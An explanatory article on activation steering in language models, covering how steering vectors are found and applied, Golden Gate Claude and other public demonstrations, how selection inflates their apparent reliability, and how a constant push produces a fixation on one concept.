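# Why activation steering can make a language model fixate on a single concept

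## What steering does inside a language model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes internally. Someone picks a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with a concept, then pushes the activity along that direction as the model generates text. This can make the model fixate on the concept, so that its output keeps returning to it even when the user's request gives no reason to. The best-known case is Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's 2024 demonstration of a model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

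Prompting changes the text a model reads, and fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the stored numbers it learned in earlier training. Steering changes only the model's activations, the temporary results it computes while processing text, so turning steering off restores the original model.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A small program then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In the formal description in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, and the writing stops when the program picks a special end-of-text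 token. Steering can change a text only by shifting these probabilities, one token at a time.

In a transformer, the design behind these models, each token starts as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and there is one for each token. The numbers the model computes at each layer are its activations. Steering depends on layers adding to the stream instead of overwriting it. Whatever enters at layer 15 is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it.

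Layers also move information between tokens through a mechanism called attention, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. In Jørgensen and Hansen's example, a sentence begins "The bar", and the vector for "bar" cannot depend on whether the sentence goes on to discuss closing times or metal. Later tokens can draw on earlier vectors, including vectors that someone has altered.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the only possible tokens were "road", "river" and "bridge", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Adding 3 to the score of "bridge" would raise its probability from 9 to 67 per cent, even with the other two scores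 unchanged.

### Features as directions

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the working assumption that a model stores a concept, such as bridges, as a direction in the residual stream vector. A direction is a pattern across all the numbers in the vector, so no single number represents the concept. A feature is a direction that tends to be active when a concept is present. The further the vector extends along that direction, the more active the feature is.

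*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic study that led to Golden Gate Claude, combines the linear hypothesis with a second assumption, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model can represent more features than its vectors have numbers by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Because the angles are not exact, a push along one such direction also moves the vector a little along many others. Jørgensen and Hansen note that the linear hypothesis is somewhat contested. It seems safest to treat "the bridge direction" as a useful approximation.

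### Finding a direction by subtraction

The cheaper way to get a steering vector, the direction along which one pushes, needs two sets of texts: one that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Run the model on both, average the activations at some layer over each set, and subtract:

v = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it)

Features the two sets share, such as being in English or being answers to questions, mostly cancel, leaving the direction in which the sets differ.

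The choice of sets varies between papers. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods, uses 72 responses that another model wrote to include the concept and 72 ordinary responses. *Steering Awareness* (2025) takes the activation on a prompt of the form "Tell me about" plus the concept, and subtracts the average over 152 neutral words. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) takes the difference within each matched pair of prompts and averages these differences. When there is no natural contrast set, a common fallback is to subtract the average over the whole dataset, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. All of these methods capture whatever separates the two sets, including unintended differences. If the bridge texts all happen to be travel writing, the vector will partly represent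 travel writing too.

Wu and colleagues trace activation steering to 2016 work on image generators and date its spread among AI safety researchers to late 2023.

### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

Subtraction requires someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, shallow network that learns thousands or millions of directions at once from a model's activations, with no list of concepts to start from. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes, for every feature i, a number fᵢ that is either zero or positive. The decoder rebuilds the vector from those numbers:

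x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, b is a constant vector, F is the number of features and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. The activation is roughly a fixed starting point plus the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by how active that feature is on this token.

Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the feature activations. The penalty drives most activations to zero, so a few features have to account for each token, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". For each feature, the encoder multiplies x by a learned vector, adds an offset and replaces any negative result with zero.

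An SAE has many more features than its input has numbers. The one in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. The SAEs still left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and roughly 65 per cent of the features in the largest one were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

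Steering with an SAE uses a feature's decoder direction dᵢ as the steering vector v. Jørgensen and Hansen explain why the encoder's vector is the wrong choice. The encoder only has to detect the feature, and what helps detection may include more than the concept itself, whereas the decoder has to produce the feature's contribution to the activation.

The SAE's directions come without labels, which people add afterwards based on the texts that activate each feature most. For one feature in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, those texts mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an automated method. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gave Claude snippets that activated a feature, both weakly and strongly, and asked what they had in common. It then checked whether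 the label could be used to distinguish texts that activated the feature from texts that didn't. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), a second model tests the label by using it to predict how active the feature will be on example texts. These procedures are all based on what activates a feature, so a label that passes them can still be a poor guide to what happens when someone activates the feature artificially.

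Researchers can also combine the two methods. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compares average feature activations on a target set and a neutral set, keeps the features with the largest difference and builds a vector from their decoder directions. Such a vector plausibly carries fewer unrelated attributes than one made by plain subtraction, but the evidence on SAE vectors is mixed. Wu and colleagues tested both methods on AxBench, where another model grades the text for the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. Subtraction averaged 0.239 out of 2, and single SAE features averaged 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen reran the benchmark with features they matched to topic tags from the Stack Exchange forums, and got results close to those of a light form of fine-tuning. The choice and naming of the feature appear to explain much of the gap between subtraction and single SAE features.

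### Adding and clamping

With a direction in hand there are two ways to push. Adding puts the same amount on top of whatever is there:

x becomes x + αv

Clamping brings the feature to a fixed value c, whatever its current activation f was:

x becomes x + (c − f)v

If a residual stream had only three numbers, a feature's direction could be v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. Multiplying the matching numbers in v and x and summing the products gives f, the feature's activity in x. For x = (1, 2, 0.5), f = 0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = 1. Adding with α = 4 adds 4v = (2.4, 0, 3.2), which changes x to (3.4, 2, 3.7) and raises f to 5. Clamping to c = 4 instead adds only (4 − 1)v = (1.8, 0, 2.4), which changes x to (2.8, 2, 2.9) and raises f to 4. The middle number of x stays at 2 in both cases because the middle number of v is 0.

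The two operations diverge once the concept is already present:

| x before | f before | After adding 4v | After clamping to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0.5) | 1 | (3.4, 2, 3.7), f = 5 | (2.8, 2, 2.9), f = 4 |
| (3, 1, 1.5) | 3 | (5.4, 1, 4.7), f = 7 | (3.6, 1, 2.3), f = 4 |
| (3.6, 1, 4.8) | 6 | (6, 1, 8), f = 10 | (2.4, 1, 3.2), f = 4 |

In the last row, clamping lowers the feature's activation, while adding still raises it. With adding, a token that is already about bridges therefore ends up with a higher activation than any other token.

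A real SAE computes f with its encoder, a step the toy example skips. The SAE's reconstruction x̂ of an activation x is never exact, so x = x̂ + e, where e is whatever the SAE missed. The clamping formula follows from this split. Jørgensen and Hansen, who follow the procedure of Templeton and colleagues, run the encoder, change one feature's value from f to c, decode, and add e back unchanged. The other features keep their values, so the decoded vector is x̂ + (c − f)v, and adding e gives x + (c − f)v. A feature can also be clamped to a negative value, which the encoder never outputs, and Goodfire does this to block a feature.

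Steering gives later layers a vector that the model did not compute on its own. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

Steering also requires choosing where to push. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp at every token, including the marker that opens the text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds its vector at every token of the prompt and the answer, while *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* does so only during the answer. *Steering Awareness* pushes once, at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way up the layers. A push at a single token can reach later words only through attention, whereas a push at every token is applied again at each new word.

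### Units of strength

Steering strength is how far the activations move along the steering vector, and the literature has no standard unit for it. Wu and colleagues multiply a steering factor by the highest activation observed for the feature. *Steering Awareness* multiplies its difference vector at whatever length the subtraction happened to give it, so the data partly set the strength. Anthropic, in a 2024 study of features tied to social bias, reports a steering factor of its own. Others use these:

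| Source | What the number means | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | multiple of the feature's highest observed activation | −1 to 1 |
| *Interpretability without actionability* | multiple of the feature's average activation over correctly flagged cases | 1 or 2 |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | raw value at which they clamp the feature | 100 to 575 |
| *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* | raw multiple of a vector of length 1 | −2,000 to 1,000, in a control with random directions |
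| *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* | raw multiple of the decoder vector | 5 |

A strength of 5 in one row and 500 in another need not mean that the second push was stronger.

Activation size differs between models, layers and even parts of one conversation. In the Qwen model that *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* examines, the average activation has a length of 1,577 on prompts and about 840 on answers. A steering vector of length 1,000 is therefore about 63 per cent as long as the average activation while the model reads the prompt, and 119 per cent as long while it writes the answer. Templeton and colleagues rescale all activations to a standard average size before they train their SAEs, so their raw values are on a different scale.

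Papers often leave out the facts needed to convert between units of strength. For example, a push might have a length of 10 in a layer where activations have an average length of 20, along a feature whose highest observed activation is 5. Its strength is 10 as a multiple of a unit vector, 2 as a multiple of the highest activation and 0.5 as a fraction of the average activation length. If the vector came from subtraction and has a length of 4, the same push has a strength of 2.5 as a multiple of that vector. Clamping is harder to convert because c is the feature's final level, and the push needed to reach it, c − f, changes from token to token.

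The fraction of the activation's length is probably the most informative of these measures for comparing models, since it gives the size of the change relative to the original activation. The multiple of the highest activation is better for judging how far steering has pushed a feature beyond its range on ordinary text. Neither measure gives a strength that works in every case. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength separately for each feature because they did not expect one value to suit them all.

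## Golden Gate Claude and other public demonstrations

### Anthropic's bridge model

Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on 21 May 2024. Later that week it put a steered copy of Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized model, on its public chat site. Anyone could switch to "Golden Gate Claude" by clicking a small logo of the bridge. The demonstration lasted 24 hours.

The feature behind Golden Gate Claude is labeled 34M/31164353, meaning feature number 31,164,353 in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained. They chose the model's middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. The bridge feature is active on pictures of the bridge as well as on text about it, although they trained the SAE only on text.

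Golden Gate Claude is commonly reported to have run with the Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped at ten times its highest observed activation. Anthropic did not give a figure in its announcement, so the exact strength is uncertain. If the reported figure is right, the feature was ten times as active on a question about money as on the text that naturally activated it most.

In Anthropic's examples, the model recommended spending $10 on driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. If asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably say it looked like the bridge.

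In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison asked the model for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". A recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included instructions to wipe away any fog and pour the chocolate over "the bridge/brick combination", which would stay open to pedestrians while it dried.

In all of these examples, the model still produced the kind of text the user had asked for, but made it about the bridge. The spending advice fits a budget of $10, the love story has a lover and an obstacle, and the recipe has its steps in a sensible order. Changing the subject sometimes did little harm, since a toll is a real way to spend $10. But it made the answer about the pelican false, because the model gave the bird properties that belong to the bridge.

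Anthropic called the method a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, which is a fair description of the intervention because it altered one feature. The effect on the text was much less precise, as the pelican example shows, and Anthropic warned users of unexpected and "even jarring" behaviour. Anthropic only later measured how steering affects accuracy on unrelated questions, and it used other features in those tests.

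### A game of not mentioning the bridge

*golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024) is a conversation containing 15 of the model's replies, so it shows behavior over a longer exchange that short excerpts can't. Below each reply, the chat site displayed a notice telling users not to expect "reasonable" responses.

The first reply welcomed the user to the Golden Gate Bridge and described the view. When the user asked who it was, the model correctly said it was Claude, made by Anthropic, and added that it was "particularly fascinated by the Golden Gate Bridge". It also wrote that it had no physical form. In Anthropic's example, the model described itself as the bridge when asked about its appearance, but it never did so in this conversation.

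The user then asked the model why it kept mentioning the bridge. The model replied that it didn't. It said its first message had not mentioned the bridge at all and had "only described views of the iconic bridge", but that message names the Golden Gate Bridge in its second sentence.

Next the user proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. The model mentioned "the iconic San Francisco bridge" while accepting. When the user asked how it was doing, it wrote about low fog and the marine winds of the bay area, in the only one of the 15 replies that did not mention a bridge. When the user asked again who it was, it offered to recreate San Francisco's landmarks digitally. The user declared the round lost, and the model agreed.

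In the second round, the user asked where the model was. It mentioned a bright orange colour and churning fog, then called these hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. When the user asked why it had mentioned San Francisco, the model replied that it had not yet done so in this round, but it named the city twice in that reply. The user told the model that it had lost again, and it agreed again. The third round ended after one answer, which described the Golden Gate Bridge rising "majestically into the air" to the west. When the user pointed this out, the model wrote that it could not resist mentioning the bridge and might as well embrace it.

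Apart from the choice of topic, the steering left the model's ability to hold a conversation largely intact. The replies are grammatical, and each responds to the message before it. The model restated the rule correctly, recognised the start of a new round and accepted the user's rulings. In the reply about fog, it followed the literal wording of the rule while staying close to the forbidden subject.

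The transcript is weaker evidence of fixation than it first appears, because the user talked about the bridge too. Only five of the user's questions were neutral, and the model mentioned the bridge or its surroundings in all five answers. But the user asked four of those questions after introducing the game. By then, the text from which the model predicted its next words already contained "San Francisco" and "Golden Gate Bridge", as it would have for an unsteered model. The first "who are you?" is better evidence, although the model's greeting had already named the bridge.

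The false denials are also hard to interpret, because chat models sometimes give wrong accounts of what they wrote earlier even without steering. Since riceissa did not hold the same conversation with ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet, there is no way to tell how much the steering contributed.

### Weddings, sliders and public catalogues

Turner and colleagues had produced a similar fixation a year earlier without an SAE. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), they steered GPT-2-XL, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019, towards talk of weddings. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) summarises the method as adding the activation difference between two contrasting prompts to the residual stream. This is the simplest form of the subtraction method, using one pair of prompts instead of two large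 sets of texts.

The weddings vector shows that a fixation like Golden Gate Claude's does not require an SAE. Pushing a model along a suitable direction can produce one whether the direction comes from subtracting activations or from an SAE's dictionary of millions of features. Anthropic added a direction that nobody had specified in advance, a far more capable model and an audience of ordinary users.

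Those users could not change the feature or its strength. In September 2024 Goodfire opened a chat site that let users change both. It ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with an SAE at layer 19. The strongest push it allowed was equal to a feature's highest observed activation, while the commonly reported figure for Golden Gate Claude is ten times the highest activation.

Goodfire's site also suggested features to try. For a chosen token in the model's output, it calculated how much a small change in each feature would affect that token's score, compared with the average score across the vocabulary. It added up these effects over all positions in the text and listed the features with the largest totals. This gave visitors a much better starting point than features picked at random from the dictionary, because the suggested features already had some influence on what the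 model was writing.

Goodfire found that, even with this help, some features had little or no effect when steered, while others that looked very similar were easy to steer. It tentatively suggests that the model spreads some features across several layers. An SAE at layer 19 would then capture only part of such a feature, and later layers would compute the rest as if nothing had changed.

Strengthening a single feature was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but suppressing one often required setting several features to negative values. Goodfire's SAE had learned groups of "echo" features that respond to similar inputs, and the company suspected that the model can restore a suppressed feature by other means. If so, it is easier to build a demonstration that makes a model fixate on a concept than one that removes an existing behaviour.

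Goodfire got its best steering features by training on a million real chatbot conversations. A broader mix of texts produced a more diverse set of features, many of them interpretable, but they seemed much less suitable for steering. Goodfire conjectured that features become interpretable during training before they become useful for steering. The company removed a large share of the harmful features before release, and it has since retired the site.

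Neuronpedia, an open platform for exploring and steering model internals, covers a much wider range. Its catalogue includes SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, with contributions from Goodfire, Alibaba and independent researchers. Visitors can look up features that nobody picked for display, which makes the catalogue a useful corrective to any single demonstration.

### Pushing every neuron in a model

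By the autumn of 2026 enthusiasts had turned to an even simpler source of steering directions, the model's own neurons. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of thousands of neurons that processes each token's vector separately. Each neuron computes one number. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the MLP multiplies this number by a fixed vector belonging to the neuron and adds the result to the residual stream. Changing a neuron's number therefore steers the model along that neuron's vector, and does not require training an SAE or collecting contrasting texts.

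Most demonstrations of this kind show a handful of neurons, but the *Neuron Persona Library* covers every MLP neuron in one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers with 12,288 MLP neurons each. It pushes each of the 442,368 neurons separately, once up and once down, and asks the model "Who are you?" each time. Without a push, Qwen3-8B answers that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud.

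The push follows this formula:

h becomes h ± α · r · w / |w|

Here h is the residual stream vector after the neuron's layer, w is the neuron's fixed vector, and |w| is its length. r is the median length of the residual stream vectors at that layer while the model reads the prompt. Dividing w by its length leaves a vector of length 1, so α is the length of the push relative to a typical activation's. If r were 100, a push with α = 1.25 would have a length of 125.

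The creators began at α = 1.25. If the reply was incoherent, they tried 1.0, then 0.75, then 0.5, and kept the first coherent reply. These pushes are large, since even the weakest is half as long as a typical activation. The model always picked its most probable next token, so its word choice was not random.

Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, classified the replies. It saw each reply alongside the model's normal answer, assigned a category and a short description, and rated the reply from 0 to 10 for weirdness and for coherence. It also named the persona, if there was one. No human has checked the labels. The published counts break down as follows:

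| Reply to "Who are you?" | Number | Share of 884,736 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to be someone or something other than an AI | 34,220 | 3.9% |
| Off-topic | 35,074 | 4.0% |
| Still an assistant, but changed, with a weirdness rating of 6 or more | 8,827 | 1.0% |
| Everything else | 806,615 | 91.2% |

The last row includes normal answers, mild changes and replies that stayed incoherent at every strength. The figure of 34,220 is a number of replies, and one neuron can contribute two, one for each direction. So between 3.9 and 7.7 per cent of neurons produced at least one persona.

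Some of these personas are fragile. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when the creators processed the same prompt in a different batch, alongside different prompts. Batching can alter the rounding in a model's arithmetic, and a tiny difference can change one word and, as a result, the words that follow. Clear personas were more stable. The creators reran 580 of them in three batch arrangements, and 536 (92 per cent) reproduced. This rate probably overstates the stability of the full 34,220 because it covers only clear cases.

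We also can't tell from the library how much of the effect depends on the particular neuron. Adding a vector longer than the activation itself might displace the standard answer "I am Qwen" in almost any direction, and the published method doesn't compare the results with random directions. The high share of unremarkable replies suggests that direction matters, but adding random vectors of equal length would be a better test.

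### How selection makes steering look reliable

The link preview for the *Neuron Persona Library* shows neuron 271 of layer 7. Pushing that neuron's activation up made Qwen3-8B answer "I am a smallpox virus." The example is well chosen to attract visitors, but it is one of 884,736 replies, and about 96 per cent of pushes produced no persona. Someone who saw only the preview might wrongly conclude that every neuron holds an identity.

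A rate of 3.9 per cent is still high enough to make striking examples easy to find. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in n random attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.0387, someone who drew neurons and directions at random and followed the library's procedure would have a better than even chance of finding a persona within 18 attempts, and a 98 per cent chance within 100. Readers of a post that shows only the successful neuron cannot tell how many attempts its author made.

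The steering strength is also selected. The *Neuron Persona Library* generated 1,891,603 replies to fill 884,736 entries, one for each pair of neuron and direction. The other 1,006,867 replies were retries, each made because the previous reply was incoherent, so more than half of all the replies were incoherent and had to be replaced. Each pair was allowed at most three retries, so at least 38 per cent of the pairs must have produced incoherent text at the strongest push. A visitor to the library sees a coherent smallpox virus persona but none of the failed attempts at other strengths. Because the library combines replies from different strengths, the 3.9 per cent is not the success rate at any single strength.

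The choice of prompt can also make an effect easier to see. In *These neurons control territorial claims*, Benson shows how pushing 14 individual neurons in Qwen3.5-4B changes which country the model names as the owner of various regions. The model has 32 layers with 9,216 neurons each, so these 14 are about one neuron in 21,000. Benson labels one group of prompts "Chosen to make the neuron's influence visible." This is a sensible way to illustrate an effect, but examples chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

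Once a demonstration spreads through the press, it is harder to tell how selectively the example was chosen. The Vietnamese outlet VTC News, in *Chatbot AI trở nên độc ác* ("AI chatbot turns cruel"), reported on a viral post about neuron 3838 in layer 34 of Qwen3.8 27B. Pushing the neuron reportedly made the model write scenes of torture and burning, and a weaker push still produced violent text. The article noted that nobody had independently confirmed the result, but it did not say how many other neurons the experimenter had tried.

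Golden Gate Claude was also a selected case. Templeton and colleagues presented the bridge feature as one of four examples chosen for their straightforward interpretations, and stated that these were not representative of all features. They had about 12 million features to choose from, excluding those that were never active in their sample. The Golden Gate Bridge is also an unusually good subject for a public demonstration. It has a distinctive name, colour and setting, so users notice at once when it turns up in a recipe. A feature for a punctuation habit could affect the text just as strongly without attracting attention.

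Steering tested the bridge feature's label, but not the smallpox virus label of neuron 271. Templeton and colleagues named the bridge feature after the texts that activate it. That name implied that strengthening the feature would make the model write about the bridge, a prediction that could have failed but came true. The *Neuron Persona Library* names a neuron after the reply that a push produced, so its label for neuron 271 predicts nothing new and is no evidence that the neuron responds to text about smallpox. Both examples were selected, which makes them weaker evidence about typical features or neurons.

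Neurons can also pass such a test. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in advance, based on what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, and these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Single-neuron steering therefore can't be explained away as the result of searching through neurons until one worked. A demonstration is stronger evidence when researchers choose what to steer with before they know the steered output.

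Chawla and Dhiman tried four single-neuron recipes from an online catalogue called Neuronary on Qwen3.5-4B, aiming to create a chatbot character who was guarded but intermittently warm. None gave the style they wanted at the strength they tested, but two of the neurons still introduced the topics they were named after. "Partner" inserted the word "partner" and "Sleepy" brought in sleep. "Second Guesser" repeated the prompt or dropped the character, while "Secret obsession" produced repetitive, incoherent text. A word or topic seems to carry over to new prompts more easily than a subtle manner does. Chawla and Dhiman also cite other replications in which single-neuron effects varied with the strength, the context and the numerical precision at which the model ran.

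Their own search involved a lot of selection. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages and ranked neurons by how differently each responded to the two versions. The first neurons they found had little effect or made the character sound like a help desk. After rewriting the examples in the character's own voice, they found neuron 7515 of layer 9.

They then tested the neuron on fresh prompts, comparing it with the unsteered model and with three random neurons from the same layer, using pushes of equal length. Most public demonstrations omit this step. Three language models, without knowing which replies were steered, rated each reply's emotional distance from 1 to 5, with 27 replies per condition. The average was about 1.1 without steering. With a push 30 per cent as long as a typical activation, it was between 1.2 and 2.0 for the random neurons and between 2.6 and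 3.0 for neuron 7515. Neuron 7515 clearly had an effect beyond that of the random neurons. But the random neurons also made the character more distant, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited neuron 7515 with an effect that partly comes from pushing any neuron.

At the same strength in this test, the character that was supposed to be distant responded to news of a friend's new job with "OMG that's insane", the kind of reply that people would leave out of a demonstration.

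## How a constant push turns into a fixation

Golden Gate Claude probably came to fixate on the bridge in four steps, without any instruction to talk about it. First, steering moved the activations in the same direction at every token, whatever the user had asked. Second, later layers responded much as they do when the concept is present. Third, words related to the bridge became more probable. Fourth, once the model had written one of those words, it predicted the next words from text that included it, which made further mentions even more probable.

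Nobody has traced all the steps from the feature to the replies in Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic published the feature and the replies, but the evidence for the steps in between comes from smaller open models, whose activations researchers can inspect and change.

### From the push to the next word

Anthropic clamped the bridge feature to a fixed value, so the push was smaller where the feature was already active. But at the commonly reported setting, the push on ordinary text was always nine to ten times the feature's highest observed activation, so a question about money received almost the same push as a question about the bridge.

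The push can reach the output by two routes. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the final vector of a steered transformer as

h + αv + R(α)

Here h is the activation at the steered layer, αv is the push, which remains in the final vector, and R(α) is everything the later layers add. To score a token, the model rescales the final vector, multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in a stored vector for that token, and sums the products. A push that resembles the stored vector for "bridge" therefore raises the score of "bridge" directly, even if it doesn't change what the later layers add.

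Without the rescaling, the toy push from earlier, 4v = (2.4, 0, 3.2), would raise the score of "bridge" by 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 if that word's stored vector were (0.5, 0, 0.5). It would leave the score of "river" unchanged if that word's stored vector were (−0.4, 0, 0.3), since −0.96 + 0.96 = 0.

The second route runs through R(α). Later layers compute with the pushed vector as they would with any other, so they can add associations that the direction does not contain, such as fog or tolls. How much each route contributed to Golden Gate Claude's fixation is unknown.

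*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's response as a change in log-odds. The log-odds of something with probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If a concept is represented as a direction, how far an activation extends along that direction determines the log-odds that the concept is present. A push of strength m adds a·m to the log-odds, where a is the same for every input. The model then behaves as if the concept had been more probable from the start.

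They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with sets of 1,000 questions, each set about one persona, such as a narcissist. Each question asked whether the model would make a particular statement. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general bias towards "Yes" could not produce the result. Within a moderate range of steering strengths, the average probability of a matching answer followed the S-shaped curve that a constant addition to the log-odds predicts. The pattern failed at very high strengths, and steering had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini-instruct. The experiment measured only the model's answers, so the idea that later layers treat the push as evidence is an interpretation, though it fits the curve well.

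*Stories in Space* (2026) uses a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's activations how strongly a text expresses a concept. Stronger steering changed the probe's estimates more, and steering towards sadness also changed the estimate for anger. But a linear probe's output changes whenever the activations move along the probe's direction, so it can rise even if later layers don't use the change.

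Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven models and listed the most probable next tokens under a very strong push. The lists included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for steering towards joy, and "cardiovascular" and "patients" for steering towards medicine. The words fitted the concept better when the push was applied at a middle or late layer. As the strength increased, most concept words first gained probability, then lost it to a few whose probability kept rising.

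Much of the early rise is invisible to someone reading the output. A word whose probability grows from one in a million to one in ten thousand becomes a hundred times more likely, but it will still be missing from almost every answer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a count of mentions can therefore look flat while the probabilities are already changing. In their experiments, another model judged whether sampled answers contained the concept, and the share that did usually followed an S-shaped curve as the steering strength increased. A user turning up the strength can therefore see the concept appear suddenly even when the change inside the model is steady.

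### A small change per word, a large one per answer

The change at each token can be small, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose words about the bridge together have a probability of 0.1 per cent at each token. Steering adds 3 to their scores (logits) and leaves all other scores unchanged. This multiplies the odds of a bridge word by e³, or about 20, and raises the probability to about 2 per cent.

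If the tokens are independent, the earlier formula for repeated attempts puts the chance of at least one bridge word in an answer of 100 tokens at about 10 per cent without steering and about 86 per cent with it. Other pushes give these results:

| Added to the scores of bridge words | Probability per token | Chance of a mention in 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 52% |
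| 3 | 2.0% | 86% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 29% | almost 100% |

With an addition of 3, about 98 per cent of the tokens are still words unrelated to the bridge. Each of those words is only about 2 per cent less probable than before, and their probabilities relative to one another are unchanged. Because steering acts on one token at a time, its effect is narrow enough that a recipe can keep its grammar and structure. The effect is still striking, because people judge whole answers and most users will see the bridge in theirs. At an addition of 6, more than a quarter of all tokens would be bridge words, and the text would start to become repetitive.

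A real push also changes the scores of unrelated words, because feature directions overlap. The probability of bridge words before the push also varies from token to token. A bridge is a much more natural continuation of "San Francisco's most famous" than of "two cups of". Adding 3 to a word's score raises a probability of 10 per cent to 69 per cent, but raises one of 0.0001 per cent to only 0.002 per cent.

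Suppose a bridge word could fit at only one place in a 100-token answer, with a probability of 10 per cent there and zero elsewhere. The average per token is still 0.1 per cent, and the chance of a mention without steering is still 10 per cent. Steering raises that chance to 69 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when the probability is spread evenly across the tokens.

Uneven probabilities may also explain why Golden Gate Claude still wrote the kind of text the user asked for. A constant push has its largest effect where the request leaves room for the concept. Advice on spending $10 has to include something to buy, and a love story needs someone or something to love. The bridge could fill either role without changing the surrounding sentences. This explanation fits Anthropic's examples, but testing it would require measuring the probabilities of the alternatives at those points in the text.

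### How a mention leads to more mentions

The example treats every token as independent, but a language model predicts each token from all the earlier ones. After a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, another mention is more likely even in an ordinary model. If one mention added another 1 to the scores of bridge words, their probability in the steered example would rise from 2 to about 5 per cent, and the average wait for the next bridge word would fall from about 51 tokens to about 19.

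Steering at a middle layer alters that layer and the ones above it. The layers below compute from the text alone, so they respond to the bridge only once the word appears there. The steered layer then receives activations that already represent the bridge, and steering adds to them. The upper layers can also use attention to draw on every earlier token whose vector was steered.

Bigelow and colleagues measured how text and steering combine. They placed up to 128 examples of persona-matching answers before each question and varied the steering strength at the same time. Their model of the result is

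log-odds = a·m + b + γNᵏ

Here b is the starting point without steering or examples, m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and k are constants fitted to the data. Since k is below 1, each further example adds less than the one before. At steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the average answers.

Adding log-odds can change behaviour suddenly. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that an answer starts with log-odds of −4, a probability of about 2 per cent. Steering that adds 2 raises the probability to 12 per cent, and examples that add 2 would do the same on their own. Together they bring the log-odds to 0 and the probability to 50 per cent. More text that adds another 2 raises it to 88 per cent. In the experiments, with positive steering, the model needed fewer examples before the persona's answer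 became the more probable one, and the formula predicted that number closely.

This is the best evidence for the feedback step, but it is indirect. The researchers supplied the examples, whereas Golden Gate Claude wrote its own mentions of the bridge. A "Yes" to a question about narcissism is also a different kind of evidence from the word "bridge" in a recipe. The formula makes it likely that a model's own words strengthen a fixation, but it doesn't show by how much. Measuring that would require removing the push while keeping the text, or the reverse.

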